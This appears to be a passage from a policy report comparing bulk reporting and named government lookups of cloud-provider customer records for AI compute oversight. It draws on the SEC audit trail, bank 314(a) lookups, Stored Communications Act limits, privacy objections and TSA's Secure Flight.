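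As trading became faster and spread across more exchanges, regulators struggled to combine the records they received from brokers and exchanges. A trader who wants to push up a share price may send orders through three brokers to five exchanges, and each may keep its records in a different format, with no common identifier. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these records was slow, complex and prone to error, even after regulators added separate trade databases for parts of the market.

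In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers would report every order in listed shares and options, and the database would link the steps of each order from when the customer placed it to its execution or cancellation. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, and the operators reported the system complete in July 2024.

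The plan assumed that the system would take in more than 58 billion records a day, and actual volumes have been much higher. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The operators first approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million, more than four times that estimate. By March 2026, after a round of cuts, the 2026 budget was about $147 million, according to SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. SIFMA is the brokers' trade association. Its members and their customers pay most of the bill, and they have fought over it in court. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that a federal court had struck down the funding plan in July 2025 but suspended its decision while the SEC did a new economic analysis.

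The original plan also required brokers to report who their customers were. In 2020 the SEC let the operators stop collecting Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. In January 2026 it issued an order that made both changes permanent, extended the removal of names and addresses to foreign individuals and to companies, and allowed the operators to delete the customer data they already held.

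Regulators therefore still depend on blue sheets for some of the information the audit trail was supposed to provide. They can search order records for the whole market, but they have to ask brokers who placed a suspicious set of orders. SIFMA wants the SEC to retire blue sheets for shares and listed options. Without some replacement, regulators would have trillions of records but no standard way to request the identities of the customers who placed the orders.

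On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information as now to the SEC or a contractor it chooses, and the SEC would pay its own costs with money from Congress. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. According to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC considers the audit trail a necessary tool and blames its difficulties on governance, because 29 exchanges and self-regulators own it jointly. Governance is a plausible reason for the overruns, but trading volume also grew far beyond the plan, and a new owner would not change that.

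### Three forms of bulk reporting for cloud providers

A government that wanted routine data on cloud customers could copy any of these systems. It could collect the whole customer file, as the audit trail was first meant to do for investors, require a report on every customer above a compute threshold, or have providers report customers they find suspicious. No US rule now requires any of the three from cloud providers generally. The fields sketched below combine the identity data in Commerce's 2024 proposal, the chip measures in the 2026 export rule and the structure of the two bank reports.

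| | Whole customer file | Threshold report | Suspicion report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | All | Those renting more than a set amount of compute | Those whose activity the provider finds suspicious |
| When the provider sends it | When an account opens, changes or closes | When a customer passes the threshold, then monthly | Within a set number of days of becoming suspicious |
| Identity fields | Name, address, country, registration or passport number, beneficial owners, email, telephone | The same, plus the ultimate parent company and any reseller | The same, with a note of what the provider has not verified |
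| Account fields | Means of payment, login network addresses, opening and closing dates | Payer, contract dates | Accounts, payments and logins involved |
| Compute fields | None, or a monthly total | Chip type and number, TPP, data centre, dates of use | Compute used in the suspicious period |
| Free text | None | Customer's stated purpose | What happened and why it looks wrong |

The whole customer file would cover more than either bank report, because those cover only people and businesses that move a lot of cash or arouse a firm's suspicion. An agency could check at once whether the Dubai trading company was a customer, and whether it had accounts with several providers. But the government would hold a copy of records on every web shop and university that rents a server, and providers would have to update it constantly. The SEC's later solution of removing the names would not work here.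 Investigators can spot manipulation in order records without names, but they need names to check whether a particular company is a cloud customer.

The threshold report has had the most political support. In September 2023 Semafor reported that the White House was considering a rule to make cloud companies disclose customers who bought more than a certain amount of compute, and compared the rule to the reports banks file on cash transactions over $10,000. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was narrower, since it covered only certain training runs by foreign customers.

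Semafor's main objection was that the threshold would soon be out of date, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a powerful model. A customer could then build something dangerous without reaching the threshold. A fixed compute threshold would also catch more ordinary businesses over time, as the cash threshold has, because each new generation of chips reaches a given TPP with fewer units and businesses would cross the line as they replaced their hardware. The government would have to raise the threshold to exclude these businesses and lower it to keep up with algorithms, and it can't do both with one number. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told Semafor that a compute threshold catches large language models but misses tools such as facial recognition, which can do harm with far less compute.

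The counting rules would matter as much as the reporting threshold. A provider would need to add up a customer's accounts, regions and subsidiaries, just as a bank adds up deposits at different branches. It could not see what the customer rents from other providers, and the government could see those rentals only if each rental were large enough to trigger a report. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of three operators and the threshold is the export rule's 12 million TPP, the government receives no reports. With a threshold of 3 million, or about 190 H100s, it receives three reports and can add them up to about 33 million. The reporting threshold therefore needs to be well below the level that concerns the government, which means more reports about customers of no interest.

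A cloud suspicion report could use most of the four grounds that banks use. A provider might report a customer that pays through an unrelated company, splits its rentals to stay below a threshold, or logs in from a country it never mentioned. A two-person firm with no website that suddenly rents 500 GPUs would also qualify. A provider can see all of this in its billing and login records without looking at what the customer runs. The report would give an investigator the reason for suspicion as well as the customer's name.

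A cloud provider can see much less about the purpose of a customer's work than a bank can. A bank employee can often tell that a payment makes no sense for a florist, but a large training run looks similar from outside whether the model is for drug discovery or hacking. Semafor noted that using qualitative warning signs in place of a threshold would require cloud companies to spy extensively on their customers. Cloud providers also often have conflicts of interest. Microsoft, for example, rents out compute and is a major investor in OpenAI, whose competitors may be Microsoft's customers. A provider has no choice about whom to report under a threshold, but if it reports on suspicion, it could be too quick to report a rival or too slow to report a customer that spends a great deal.

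The government would also depend heavily on the judgement of a few companies. Even in banking, an industry with thousands of banks, the ten largest filers send about 45% of all suspicion reports, according to FinCEN. If one of the biggest cloud providers set its software to ignore a warning sign, there might be no other provider able to notice that sign.

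## Running a named lookup in cloud providers' records

A named lookup would require much less judgement from cloud providers, because an agency would choose the names and providers would only search for them. The steps could follow the bank procedure, but most of them are harder with cloud customers than with bank customers. US law may also forbid providers from replying without a subpoena.

### Who could ask, and about whom

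The FBI investigates hacking, BIS enforces export controls and the Treasury enforces sanctions, so each would sometimes want to know whether a named company rents servers. Because Section 314(a) covers only terrorism and money laundering, a cloud version would need its own list of offences.

A lookup in cloud records would also need a different standard of suspicion. Under the bank rules, an agency must have credible evidence against every person it names. That would work for a suspected hacker but poorly for the November 2026 export rule, which puts the licence duty on the chip supplier or the data centre. The Chinese company that rents the chips may have broken no law, unless it lied about its owners or otherwise helped with the breach. An investigator checking whether a data centre in Malaysia is over the limit would have to name its likely renters, and may suspect them of nothing.

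A cloud lookup would therefore need a second ground, such as credible evidence that the subject's use of compute puts a supplier in breach. This ground is easier to meet than the bank standard. A headquarters in Shenzhen and a rumour about a large cluster might be enough, so the clearing office would have to do more than check that the form is complete.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests a third ground for a lookup. A regulator with credible evidence that someone had trained a sophisticated model could ask cloud providers to help check whether the developer had followed the rules, much as a tax office audits selected returns. At the time, the Biden order required developers to report very large training runs, so a regulator had a rule to check. That order is no longer in force, and without a similar duty, training a large model is lawful and gives an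 agency no reason to suspect a violation.

The clearing office could be in Commerce or the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that Commerce run their scheme, and Commerce's BIS knows the chips and the companies that buy them. But BIS also investigates export violations and would probably be one of the main users of a cloud lookup, so it would often be approving its own requests. Treasury's FinCEN can also approve its own requests, but it rarely does.

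FinCEN already has a secure website and two decades of practice. It is part of the Treasury, which also has a stake in cloud policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. But FinCEN's authority covers financial businesses, so Congress would probably have to extend it to cloud providers.

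### Which companies would receive the list

Lookup requests about large AI training runs could go to a short list of providers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to Commerce, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time. Only a minority of them had AI chips, and one company often owns several. Companies have built many more since, but there are still probably far fewer operators than firms on FinCEN's list. Hacking cases would need a much longer list, because an attacker can work from a single ordinary server at a small hosting company.

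A company that owns its chips isn't a cloud customer, so no provider would find a match for it. The clearing office could send the list to that company, but it would be relying on the company to report on itself and alerting it to the lookup.

Resellers are a more common gap, because their customers do not appear in the provider's records. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, warns that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, which leaves investigators little to find even with a court order. The list would have to reach resellers too, but no bank examiner checks that a small reseller in Dubai keeps it secret, and the reseller may know the subject personally. A safer design might require resellers to give the provider their customers' identity records in advance, so that the provider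 could search them without telling the reseller whom it was looking for. But the largest providers would then hold identity data on many people who never dealt with them.

### What a provider can search

Providers that commented on Commerce's early plans said that sign-up data varies across the industry, but that providers normally require an email address and a means of payment. Heim and colleagues found a longer list in the privacy policies of six large and small providers, including legal names, telephone numbers, identity documents, tax numbers, bank details and the places customers log in from. Both descriptions are probably right. Someone who rents one server gives an email address and a card number, while a company that signs a contract for thousands of chips has to go through a sales team and a credit check.

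The 2024 proposal would have required some of these records for foreign customers. The table covers the proposal's main fields, the identity numbers that Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect, and the billing data that providers already have.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What a match is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Name and billing address | Usually, as the customer typed them | Little without a second identifier |
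| Email address and telephone number | Email almost always, telephone often | A lot if the investigator has the same one, but a customer can get a new one in minutes |
| Payment card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | One of them almost always | Good evidence of who paid, who may not be the user |
| Network (IP) addresses with login times | Yes | Leads to a network that many people may share |
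| Date of birth, passport number or company registration number | Only for customers it has checked | Separates people or companies with the same name |
| Beneficial owner | Only if it asks | May be the only link to the owner of a front company |
| Type of chip, number of chips and hours used | Yes, for billing | No evidence of identity, but shows how much the customer rented |

Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the identity information. They consider the billing records of chips and hours very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, because the provider creates them.

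A provider can also learn something about a customer's computing work without reading the customer's code or data. The number of chips, their speed and the hours rented give the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. Power use and network traffic help show what kind of work it was. A large training run keeps thousands of linked chips busy at a fairly steady rate and exchanges little data with the internet. A model serving the public constantly sends data to many outside addresses, and may slow down at night. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

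Software can sort jobs by these patterns, but the evidence for its accuracy comes mostly from laboratories. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs in an MIT dataset were 95% accurate in telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues note that researchers ran most of the test jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error sends a false report to a regulator. Errors matter less in a named lookup because the provider would classify the work of only the few customers who had already matched. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down.

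A cloud provider's reply could include more than the yes or no a bank gives. A bare "yes" would be nearly useless, because the company may be spending $40 a month on a website or renting 5,000 GPUs. The reply would need to include at least a rough range of chip-hours and the dates of use.

### Matching names to accounts

An exact search returns only accounts whose name is identical to the one on the list. If the Dubai trading company is called Desert Heron Trading LLC, an exact search misses an account named "Desert Heron Trading L.L.C." and one that a company engineer opened under the name "dht-prod".

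Matching software usually begins by removing punctuation, capital letters and endings such as "LLC", so that these differences don't prevent a match. It can then search approximately, for example by counting the letters it must add, remove or change to turn one name into the other, and returning every name within a set limit. With a limit of one letter, a search for "Desert Heron Trading" finds the misspelling "Dessert Heron Trading", but also "Desert Huron Trading", which is a different company. A higher limit would find more misspellings and more unrelated customers, and no practical limit would find an abbreviation such as "dht-prod". People's names add another difficulty, because an Arabic, Russian or Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

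Banks have the same trouble with names, but they have checked each customer's date of birth and identity number and can use these to rule out other people with the same name. A cloud provider may have only what the customer typed into a form. The account may be in the name of an employee or a project, and one company may have dozens of accounts. A bank customer also needs an account in a name that other people can pay, but a rented server works equally well under any name. Some comments to Commerce predicted, for similar reasons, that identity checks would not stop hackers.

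Cloud records have an advantage when the investigator has an identifier other than a name. If an agency has the email address or cryptocurrency wallet that a hacker used, a provider can search for exactly that and expect almost no false matches. Investigators of computer crime often have these identifiers long before they have a name. A cloud request form should therefore accept a subject without a name if the agency supplies an identifier that belongs to one person or company.

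### A worked example

An invented provider has two million accounts, 1.5 million belonging to individuals and 500,000 to companies. It receives a list of six subjects, four people and two companies. Two of the people each rent a small server in their own names, and the other two are not customers. One of the companies, Desert Heron, rents 500 GPUs, and the other uses the provider's chips through a reseller.

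The provider first receives the list with names only. One of the four people shares a name with one in 10,000 of the individual customers, which produces 150 false matches. Another shares a name with one in 30,000, which produces 50. The third name produces ten, and the fourth is so rare that it produces none. An approximate search also returns 25 companies with names like Desert Heron's and five with names like the second company's. Including the three real accounts, there are 243 apparent matches, of which 240 are false.

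At ten minutes each, an employee needs 40.5 hours, or about one working week, to review the 243 customers. Because the list contains only names, the employee has nothing to compare with the rest of each customer's file. They must either ask the agency for more details or report all the customers, nearly all of whom have no connection with the case.

The agency then adds dates of birth for the people and registration numbers for the companies. If the provider has verified these details for every account, its software can reject the namesakes automatically. Adults' birth dates are spread over roughly 20,000 days, so the chance that any of the 210 personal namesakes shares the subject's birth date is only about 1%. The employee then has three accounts to confirm, which takes half an hour.

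If the provider has those details for only one account in five, the software can reject only about 48 of the 240 namesakes, leaving 195 apparent matches. The better request then saves the employee eight hours out of forty.

The provider could also search fewer accounts. Suppose 2,000 of its two million accounts have ever rented 64 or more AI chips at once. If namesakes are as common among these customers as among the rest, searching them by name alone produces 0.24 false matches on average, so Desert Heron is usually the only result.

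| Search | True matches | False matches | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only, all accounts | 3 | 240 | 40.5 hours |
| Names and identifiers, verified for every account | 3 | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Names and identifiers, verified for one account in five | 3 | 192 | 32.5 hours |
| Names only, large chip renters | 1 | Usually 0 | 10 minutes |

The rates in this example are guesses, and a list of rare names would create far less work. Still, the example shows that an agency gains little by adding a date of birth the provider never collected, and that limiting which accounts are searched can help more than better identifiers. The limit works because it relies on billing data, which customers cannot easily fake.

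The limit also excludes the two people with small servers, who may be the subjects a hacking investigator wants, and it would miss a company that splits its chips among many small accounts. A clearing office could apply the limit to export and AI cases, and require a strong identifier, such as an email address or wallet, for requests that cover all accounts.

None of the four searches finds the second company.

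### Companies, owners and resellers

A registration number identifies a single legal entity. If Desert Heron's owner sets up a new company in Singapore and rents the chips through it, a search for the old name and number finds nothing. The provider could link the two companies only if it had asked who owns the new one.

Egan and Heim proposed that providers collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number. For each beneficial owner, providers would also collect a full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. Egan and Heim expected customers to have this information ready because banks already ask companies for it. In their later comment, they also relied on a federal rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted companies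 formed in the United States from that rule in March 2025, so the argument that customers would have the information ready now depends mainly on the banks' requests.

Even complete answers can leave out the person who matters. FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, which Egan and Heim cite, covers anyone who controls at least 25% of a company or otherwise has substantial control over it. If five partners own 20% each, none of them meets the ownership threshold, and the provider has to judge which of them is in control.

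Export cases also depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a name search can't show. Morrison Foerster mentions only headquarters in describing the test, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by people in the listed countries. A Singapore company whose only shareholder lives in Shanghai might therefore be covered under Jones Day's description but not Morrison Foerster's. An agency that sends out a list would need to tell providers whether headquarters, ownership or control counts as a match.

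The hardest case is an intermediary that is a real business. A Singapore firm with Singaporean owners might rent 800 H100s and use them to train a model for a Chinese client. The export rule covers this, but the provider's records may show only the Singapore firm. An agency's request for the Chinese client's name can then turn up no match, even if every provider searches its records correctly.

Providers could reduce this problem by asking large customers what the compute is for and whether they are renting it on to others, as Egan and Heim suggested. Heim and colleagues add that the largest customers are few enough for providers to copy the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Such checks are realistic for a customer spending $100 million but less so for one renting 800 H100s, which the export rule also covers.

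### Training runs that have already ended

The banks' 12-month look-back window suits money laundering fairly well, because a launderer tends to need accounts for as long as the money keeps coming in. But a developer needs a large cluster only while it trains the model, and can then run the model elsewhere on far fewer chips.

Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would take 60 days on 48,000 H100s working at 40% of their top speed, and would cost at least $350 million at 2023 cloud prices. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the H100's capacity as measured under the export rules, so the same number of B200s at the same efficiency would finish in about 26 days.

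Suppose Desert Heron trains a model from February to April 2027 and closes its account on 15 April. An agency first connects the company with the weapons laboratory in June 2028, when an informant describes the model. Because the account closed fourteen months earlier, the provider would have no match to report under the banks' 12-month window, but it would have one under a two-year window, which is also the retention period in the 2024 proposal.

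A longer window means more accounts to search. If the hypothetical provider closes 400,000 accounts a year, a two-year window adds 800,000 closed accounts to the two million open ones, raising the number of namesakes from 240 to about 336. The longer window would make little difference to a search restricted to large chip renters.

The stronger objection is to keeping the data at all. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US group that campaigns on privacy and technology, told Commerce that keeping records for two years was out of proportion to the risk because the duty covered every foreign customer. It argued that the records would attract the hackers the proposal was meant to stop, and that European law often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. Keeping records for a long period only for customers who rent many chips would answer much of this objection,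 and those customers' records are the most useful to keep that long.

The window also has to fit the type of record, because a provider may delete its power and network measurements long before its billing records. It could then report that Desert Heron used 500 GPUs for 60 days, but could no longer check whether the company was training a model.

A lookup could also cover pending sales. Heim and Egan reported that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, because chips were scarce. The provider's sales records may therefore contain a subject's name before the customer uses any chips. A request that covered open quotes and unsigned contracts would give an agency the chance to stop a training run, which a search of past accounts cannot do. Each such request would need an end date to keep the list of names from becoming a permanent watchlist.

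### Whether a provider may answer

A provider can search its own records without asking anyone, but the law limits when it can share the results with the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that store or process data for the public from giving the US government information about their customers unless they receive legal process such as a subpoena, the customer consents, or one of a few other exceptions applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

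Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that Commerce's 2024 proposal broke the Stored Communications Act. Richard Salgado had run Google's law enforcement and information security team, and Robert Litt had been general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Act covers "computer storage or processing services" offered to the public, and the proposal defined IaaS in nearly the same terms. Salgado and Litt argued that a provider reporting a foreign customer's training run under section 7.308 would therefore disclose information the Act protects.

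Commerce had relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which Congress granted in the 1970s. Salgado and Litt replied that a regulation or executive order can't override a statute, and that the older law's general words don't displace the later law's specific rules. Congress could have written an exception for emergencies that a president declares, but it didn't.

The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same argument in its comment and specified the legal process for each kind of record. On its reading, an agency needs at least a subpoena for a customer's name, address and means of payment, and may need a court order for login addresses. In terrorism and counter-intelligence cases, the agency could use a national security letter, a demand that the FBI can issue without a judge. The emergency exception would not help, because it requires an imminent danger of death or serious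 injury. But the Center did not object under the Act to the proposed duty to collect and keep customer records, which a lookup depends on.

Both concern routine reports, but their argument seems to apply to a lookup too, because confirming that Desert Heron is a customer discloses information about a customer. Limiting the reply to yes or no would not make it lawful. Banks avoid this problem because their privacy statute allows them to make reports that a federal rule requires, and the 314(a) regulation invokes that exception. The Stored Communications Act has no equivalent exception.

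Salgado and Litt acknowledged that Commerce might have an explanation, but the proposal did not mention the Act. The closest it came to one was a passage about European and Californian privacy law, in which Commerce claimed that its rules were consistent with national and international obligations because the information was either not protected or fell under an unspecified exemption.

A government lawyer might make two arguments. The first is that the Act covers only services offered to the public, which excludes a cluster built for one AI developer under a private contract. This has some force, since those developers are the customers the government would most want to find with an AI lookup. But a company that sells clusters to anyone who can pay is arguably still selling to the public, and the argument doesn't apply to ordinary accounts. The second is that customers have consented, because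 providers could write consent into their terms of service. The Center considered the consent exception inapplicable to the 2024 proposal, and a court might well doubt that customers had consented freely if the government required every provider to include the clause.

A better answer is for the clearing office to attach a subpoena for the six subjects to each provider's copy of the list. A provider without a match would have nothing to produce. The Center itself pointed out that an agency can compel basic customer information with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with an administrative subpoena where a law authorizes one. BIS can issue administrative subpoenas in export cases.

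This would change the bank model. The agency would need an open investigation before it could send out a name, and a third ground based only on the size of a training run would probably fail. A provider could also challenge a subpoena as too broad, since the agency would be serving fifty companies when it expected perhaps two to have anything. But the agency would get the customer's name, address and payment details with the first reply, whereas a 314(a) match usually has to be followed by a separate subpoena. It is less clear whether a subpoena would be enough for chip-hours, because the Act's list of what an agency can get that way includes the length and types of service but not the amount.

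Congress could instead add an exception to the Act, as it did in the banks' privacy law, to let providers confirm a match without a subpoena. The exception would have to be narrow, because the same definition protects people who store photographs or medical records in the cloud, and an exception for all "processing services" would open their accounts to lookups too. Limiting the exception to customers who rent more than a set amount of AI chips would avoid that and cover the accounts where matching works best.

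## Privacy: who learns what under each approach

Both approaches would reduce someone's privacy even if Congress made them lawful. Under bulk reporting, the government would learn about many customers who have done nothing wrong. With named lookups, it would learn about far fewer of them, but every provider on the distribution list would learn whom the government suspects.

In US banking, a lookup request may show a subject's name to nearly 14,000 firms, of which about nine on average have a match. The rest learn that an agency suspects someone who is not their customer. Cash reports give the government information on millions of business customers, but they don't reveal to firms whom the government suspects.

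Suppose Desert Heron, the invented trading company, rents chips from two of fifty cloud providers. The table compares a threshold report with a lookup that works like the banks' lookups.

| Party | What it learns from a threshold report | What it learns from a named lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating agency | Desert Heron's rentals, and those of any other large renter it looks up | Which two providers have Desert Heron as a customer, and perhaps how much it rents |
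| Clearing office | The details of every large renter | The names agencies submit, and the matches |
| The two providers with a match | Nothing about the investigation | That an agency suspects their customer |
| The other 48 providers | Nothing | That an agency suspects a company they don't serve |
| Desert Heron | That the government has its details, if it knows the threshold | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the request or closes its account |
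| Other large renters | That the government has their details too | Nothing, and their data stays with the provider unless staff mistake them for a subject |

Bulk reporting is better at keeping an investigation secret, because an agency can search a database without telling anyone outside government. It also makes it easier for the government to search the data years later for a purpose that nobody mentioned when the reporting began, a worry familiar from the National Security Agency's former phone-records programme.

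Agencies can reuse answers to a lookup just as widely. FinCEN allows them to use 314(a) answers in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, in risk assessments, and in intelligence work against terrorism. But there is much less to reuse, because firms send in tens of thousands of matches a year, compared with tens of millions of reports. An agency that took an interest in a new group of people would also have to send their names to the firms, and fifty compliance departments would probably notice if the list included many journalists.

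### Objections to the 2024 rule

Civil-liberties groups and industry objected to Commerce's 2024 proposal. Apart from the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, most of the objections concerned the identity files that providers would have to build.

Those files would have covered Americans too, since foreigners could otherwise avoid the checks by claiming to be American. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that few documents prove citizenship or permanent residence. A passport or green card does, and a birth certificate might, but a driving licence does not, because foreign visitors can get one. The proposal required providers to show that they had checked customers' documents but did not list which ones were acceptable. The Center expected many providers to keep copies as proof, including copies of documents from journalists and dissidents, whom a leak could endanger.

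The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that hackers might attack providers to steal these scans. It also argued that the people the government most wants to find would use stolen identities, shell companies or verified accounts bought from criminals, so honest customers would bear most of the loss of privacy.

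The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, predicted in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that governments would order providers holding "troves of customer data" to hand it over. It asked Commerce to avoid harming civil society organisations abroad. It also noted that the managers a provider names as responsible could be personally liable for breaches of the rule. That would probably lead cautious managers to keep more data than the rule required.

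Providers could avoid much of the risk of stolen scans by destroying each document once they have checked the customer, because later searches need only the details on it, such as a date of birth or a passport number. The Center asked Commerce to require prompt destruction of the documents that Americans submit, and the same rule could apply to foreigners' documents. A thief could still steal the numbers, but they are less useful than a scan for impersonating someone. Commerce could also limit full checks to customers who rent many AI chips, as Egan and Heim proposed, which would exempt most customers.

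ITIF's argument that criminals will lie is strongest for hackers. Customers who rent many chips have to deal with a sales team and pass a credit check, which is harder to do under a stolen name, though a front company may be able to.

The commenters also expected foreign customers to leave. ITIF wrote that companies abroad do not want the US government to know how they use cloud services, because their usage can reveal trade secrets. The Center added that customers who left might move to less secure providers. This argument is partly weaker than in 2024, because the November 2026 export rule makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centres about their customer checks. A company that wants a large cluster of advanced American chips may therefore face questions wherever it goes, but a small business that wants a web server can still avoid them by choosing a European host.

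European law is the hardest of these problems for the US government to solve. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, lets a company keep unused personal data to meet a legal duty, but only if EU or member-state law imposes that duty. A provider that kept a German customer's records only because of a US rule would need another justification, which a regulator could dispute.

ITIF thought a European reaction was inevitable. The EU's highest court had already struck down one agreement on transfers of personal data to the United States, in Schrems II. France's security label for cloud services in effect shuts out American firms. ITIF attributes this to fear of the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad.

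A named lookup would remove some of these objections and reduce others. The government would not receive a file on every large foreign customer, and providers would disclose nothing about foreign companies with no connection to a case. There would be no central database of cloud customers to steal, though thieves could still attack the providers one by one. European data would be transferred only for the few people who matched. The United States and the EU could cover those transfers in an agreement, as they already do for bank lookups.

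The objection to compulsory record-keeping remains, and lookups may strengthen it. With a threshold report, a provider could in principle send the data and then delete its own copy, because the government would hold the record. A lookup leaves the provider with the only copy, which it must keep for as long as the government may want to search. Lookups would also fulfill the Global Network Initiative's prediction by design, because they are regular government demands for data that an earlier rule made providers collect. Supporters can shorten the retention period and cover fewer customers, but each change reduces what a search can find.

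Constitutional law is more lenient toward disclosure rules than the commenters are. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines how US courts might treat rules that make cloud providers disclose customer data. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches of things they can reasonably expect to keep private. Customers can hardly expect to keep their chip-hours and payments private, because the provider has to know both to bill them. They can more reasonably expect privacy for what they store, because the big providers let customers hold their own encryption keys and promise not to look at the data.

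The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Lu argues that courts would probably uphold requirements to report plain facts but might scrutinize more closely a rule that made providers judge whether a customer's model was dangerous. By that reasoning, confirming a name is legally one of the safest things the government could require, and a cloud suspicion report is more open to challenge. However, banks have filed suspicion reports for decades, so a court might not see much difference.

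### The list of suspects

A lookup creates a sensitive document, the list of names. A leak can warn the subject, who can then move to another provider and wipe the servers. It can also ruin someone who turns out to be innocent. FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of leaks from the 314(a) lists, and there is none from the Treasury auditors or in FinCEN's own programme documents, so outsiders cannot tell how well nearly 14,000 firms have kept the lists secret.

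Lookup requests are riskier in one respect for cloud customers than for bank customers, because some cloud providers compete with their customers in AI. If a list named an AI developer, its rivals would learn that the government was investigating it. A list sent to fifty providers would reach far fewer recipients than FinCEN's, but the information could be more useful to some of them.

Providers may also act on the list. Under the bank rules, a firm may use a request when it decides whether to keep a customer, so a person can lose an account because an agency asked about him. A cloud provider would have strong reasons to do the same, since it would be hard to justify continuing to serve a suspected weapons laboratory. Closing the account would alert Desert Heron and might delete the evidence. A small firm wrongly on the list could quickly lose its website and customer database.

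A cloud rule could require providers to use the list only to answer the request. But a provider that knew a customer was under suspicion would then have to keep renting it chips, perhaps for months, and might reasonably ask for legal protection in return. The agency could tell providers with a match whether it objected to their closing the account. This would work for the two providers that rent to Desert Heron, but it wouldn't help if Desert Heron applied to one of the other 48 the following week, because they would have seen the name too.

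The agency may suspect and list the wrong person, or a customer may attract a subpoena because they share a name with someone the agency rightly suspects. In both cases the person affected is unlikely to find out about the request, and can't correct the mistake without knowing about it.

### Secure Flight

US airport security has used both arrangements. After the September 2001 attacks, the government gave airlines the names of people they must not carry (the No Fly List) and people who needed extra screening (the Selectee List), and each airline compared its own passengers with the lists. In 2009 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, began making the comparison itself under a programme called Secure Flight, and airlines began sending it their passengers' details.

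GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) gives TSA's aims for the change:

- end the differences between airlines' methods and, when necessary, check against more of the government's watch-list records
- stop fewer passengers by mistake
- lower the risk that someone would disclose the list
- use the results of past complaints, so that TSA would not stop the same innocent traveller again

For *Aviation Security* (2008), GAO interviewed 14 domestic airlines, which carried about 70% of domestic passengers in 2005. Not all of them looked for names similar to those on the No Fly List, and those that did handled similar names in different ways, so one airline might stop a passenger whom another would let through. TSA knew of several people on the list who had boarded international flights between 2005 and 2007 because an airline's check had failed. It generally had no such data for domestic flights.

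TSA's inspectors had done little to find these failures. The auditors found references to name-match testing in only 61 of 1,145 watch-list inspections from 2007. Until April 2008, TSA did not specify which name variations airlines had to check. Cloud providers would probably differ at least as much in how they match names, since their records are less uniform than airline bookings.

Under the old system, airlines checked passengers against only part of the watch list. In 2007, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, consider using more of it. The department replied that if airlines used more records, misidentifications would rise to "unjustifiable proportions" without a measurable gain in security. Sending airlines more names would also have disclosed more of the list to private companies.

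TSA's 2008 rule, *Secure Flight Program*, requires airlines to collect each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender and send them to TSA. TSA's computers compare these with the list and instruct the airline to print the boarding pass, print it with a mark for extra screening, or withhold it until the passenger shows identification. The airline learns about its own passengers but doesn't see the rest of the list. TSA finished taking over the matching for US airlines in June 2010 and for the foreign airlines covered by the rule in November 2010.

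It is harder to say how much the errors fell, because GAO gives no error rate for the old system. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) cites TSA data showing that Secure Flight was clearing more than 99% of passengers automatically and misidentifying fewer than 1%. It also states that more passengers had to prove their identity at the ticket counter under the old system. If two million people fly in a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20,000 wrongly stopped, although the real rate may have been much lower.

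Complaints don't settle the question either. Travellers sent the department about 32,000 applications for redress in 2009 and 36,000 in 2010, but the list was growing and several airlines were encouraging people to apply. The form also didn't show whether a mistaken match had caused the complaint.

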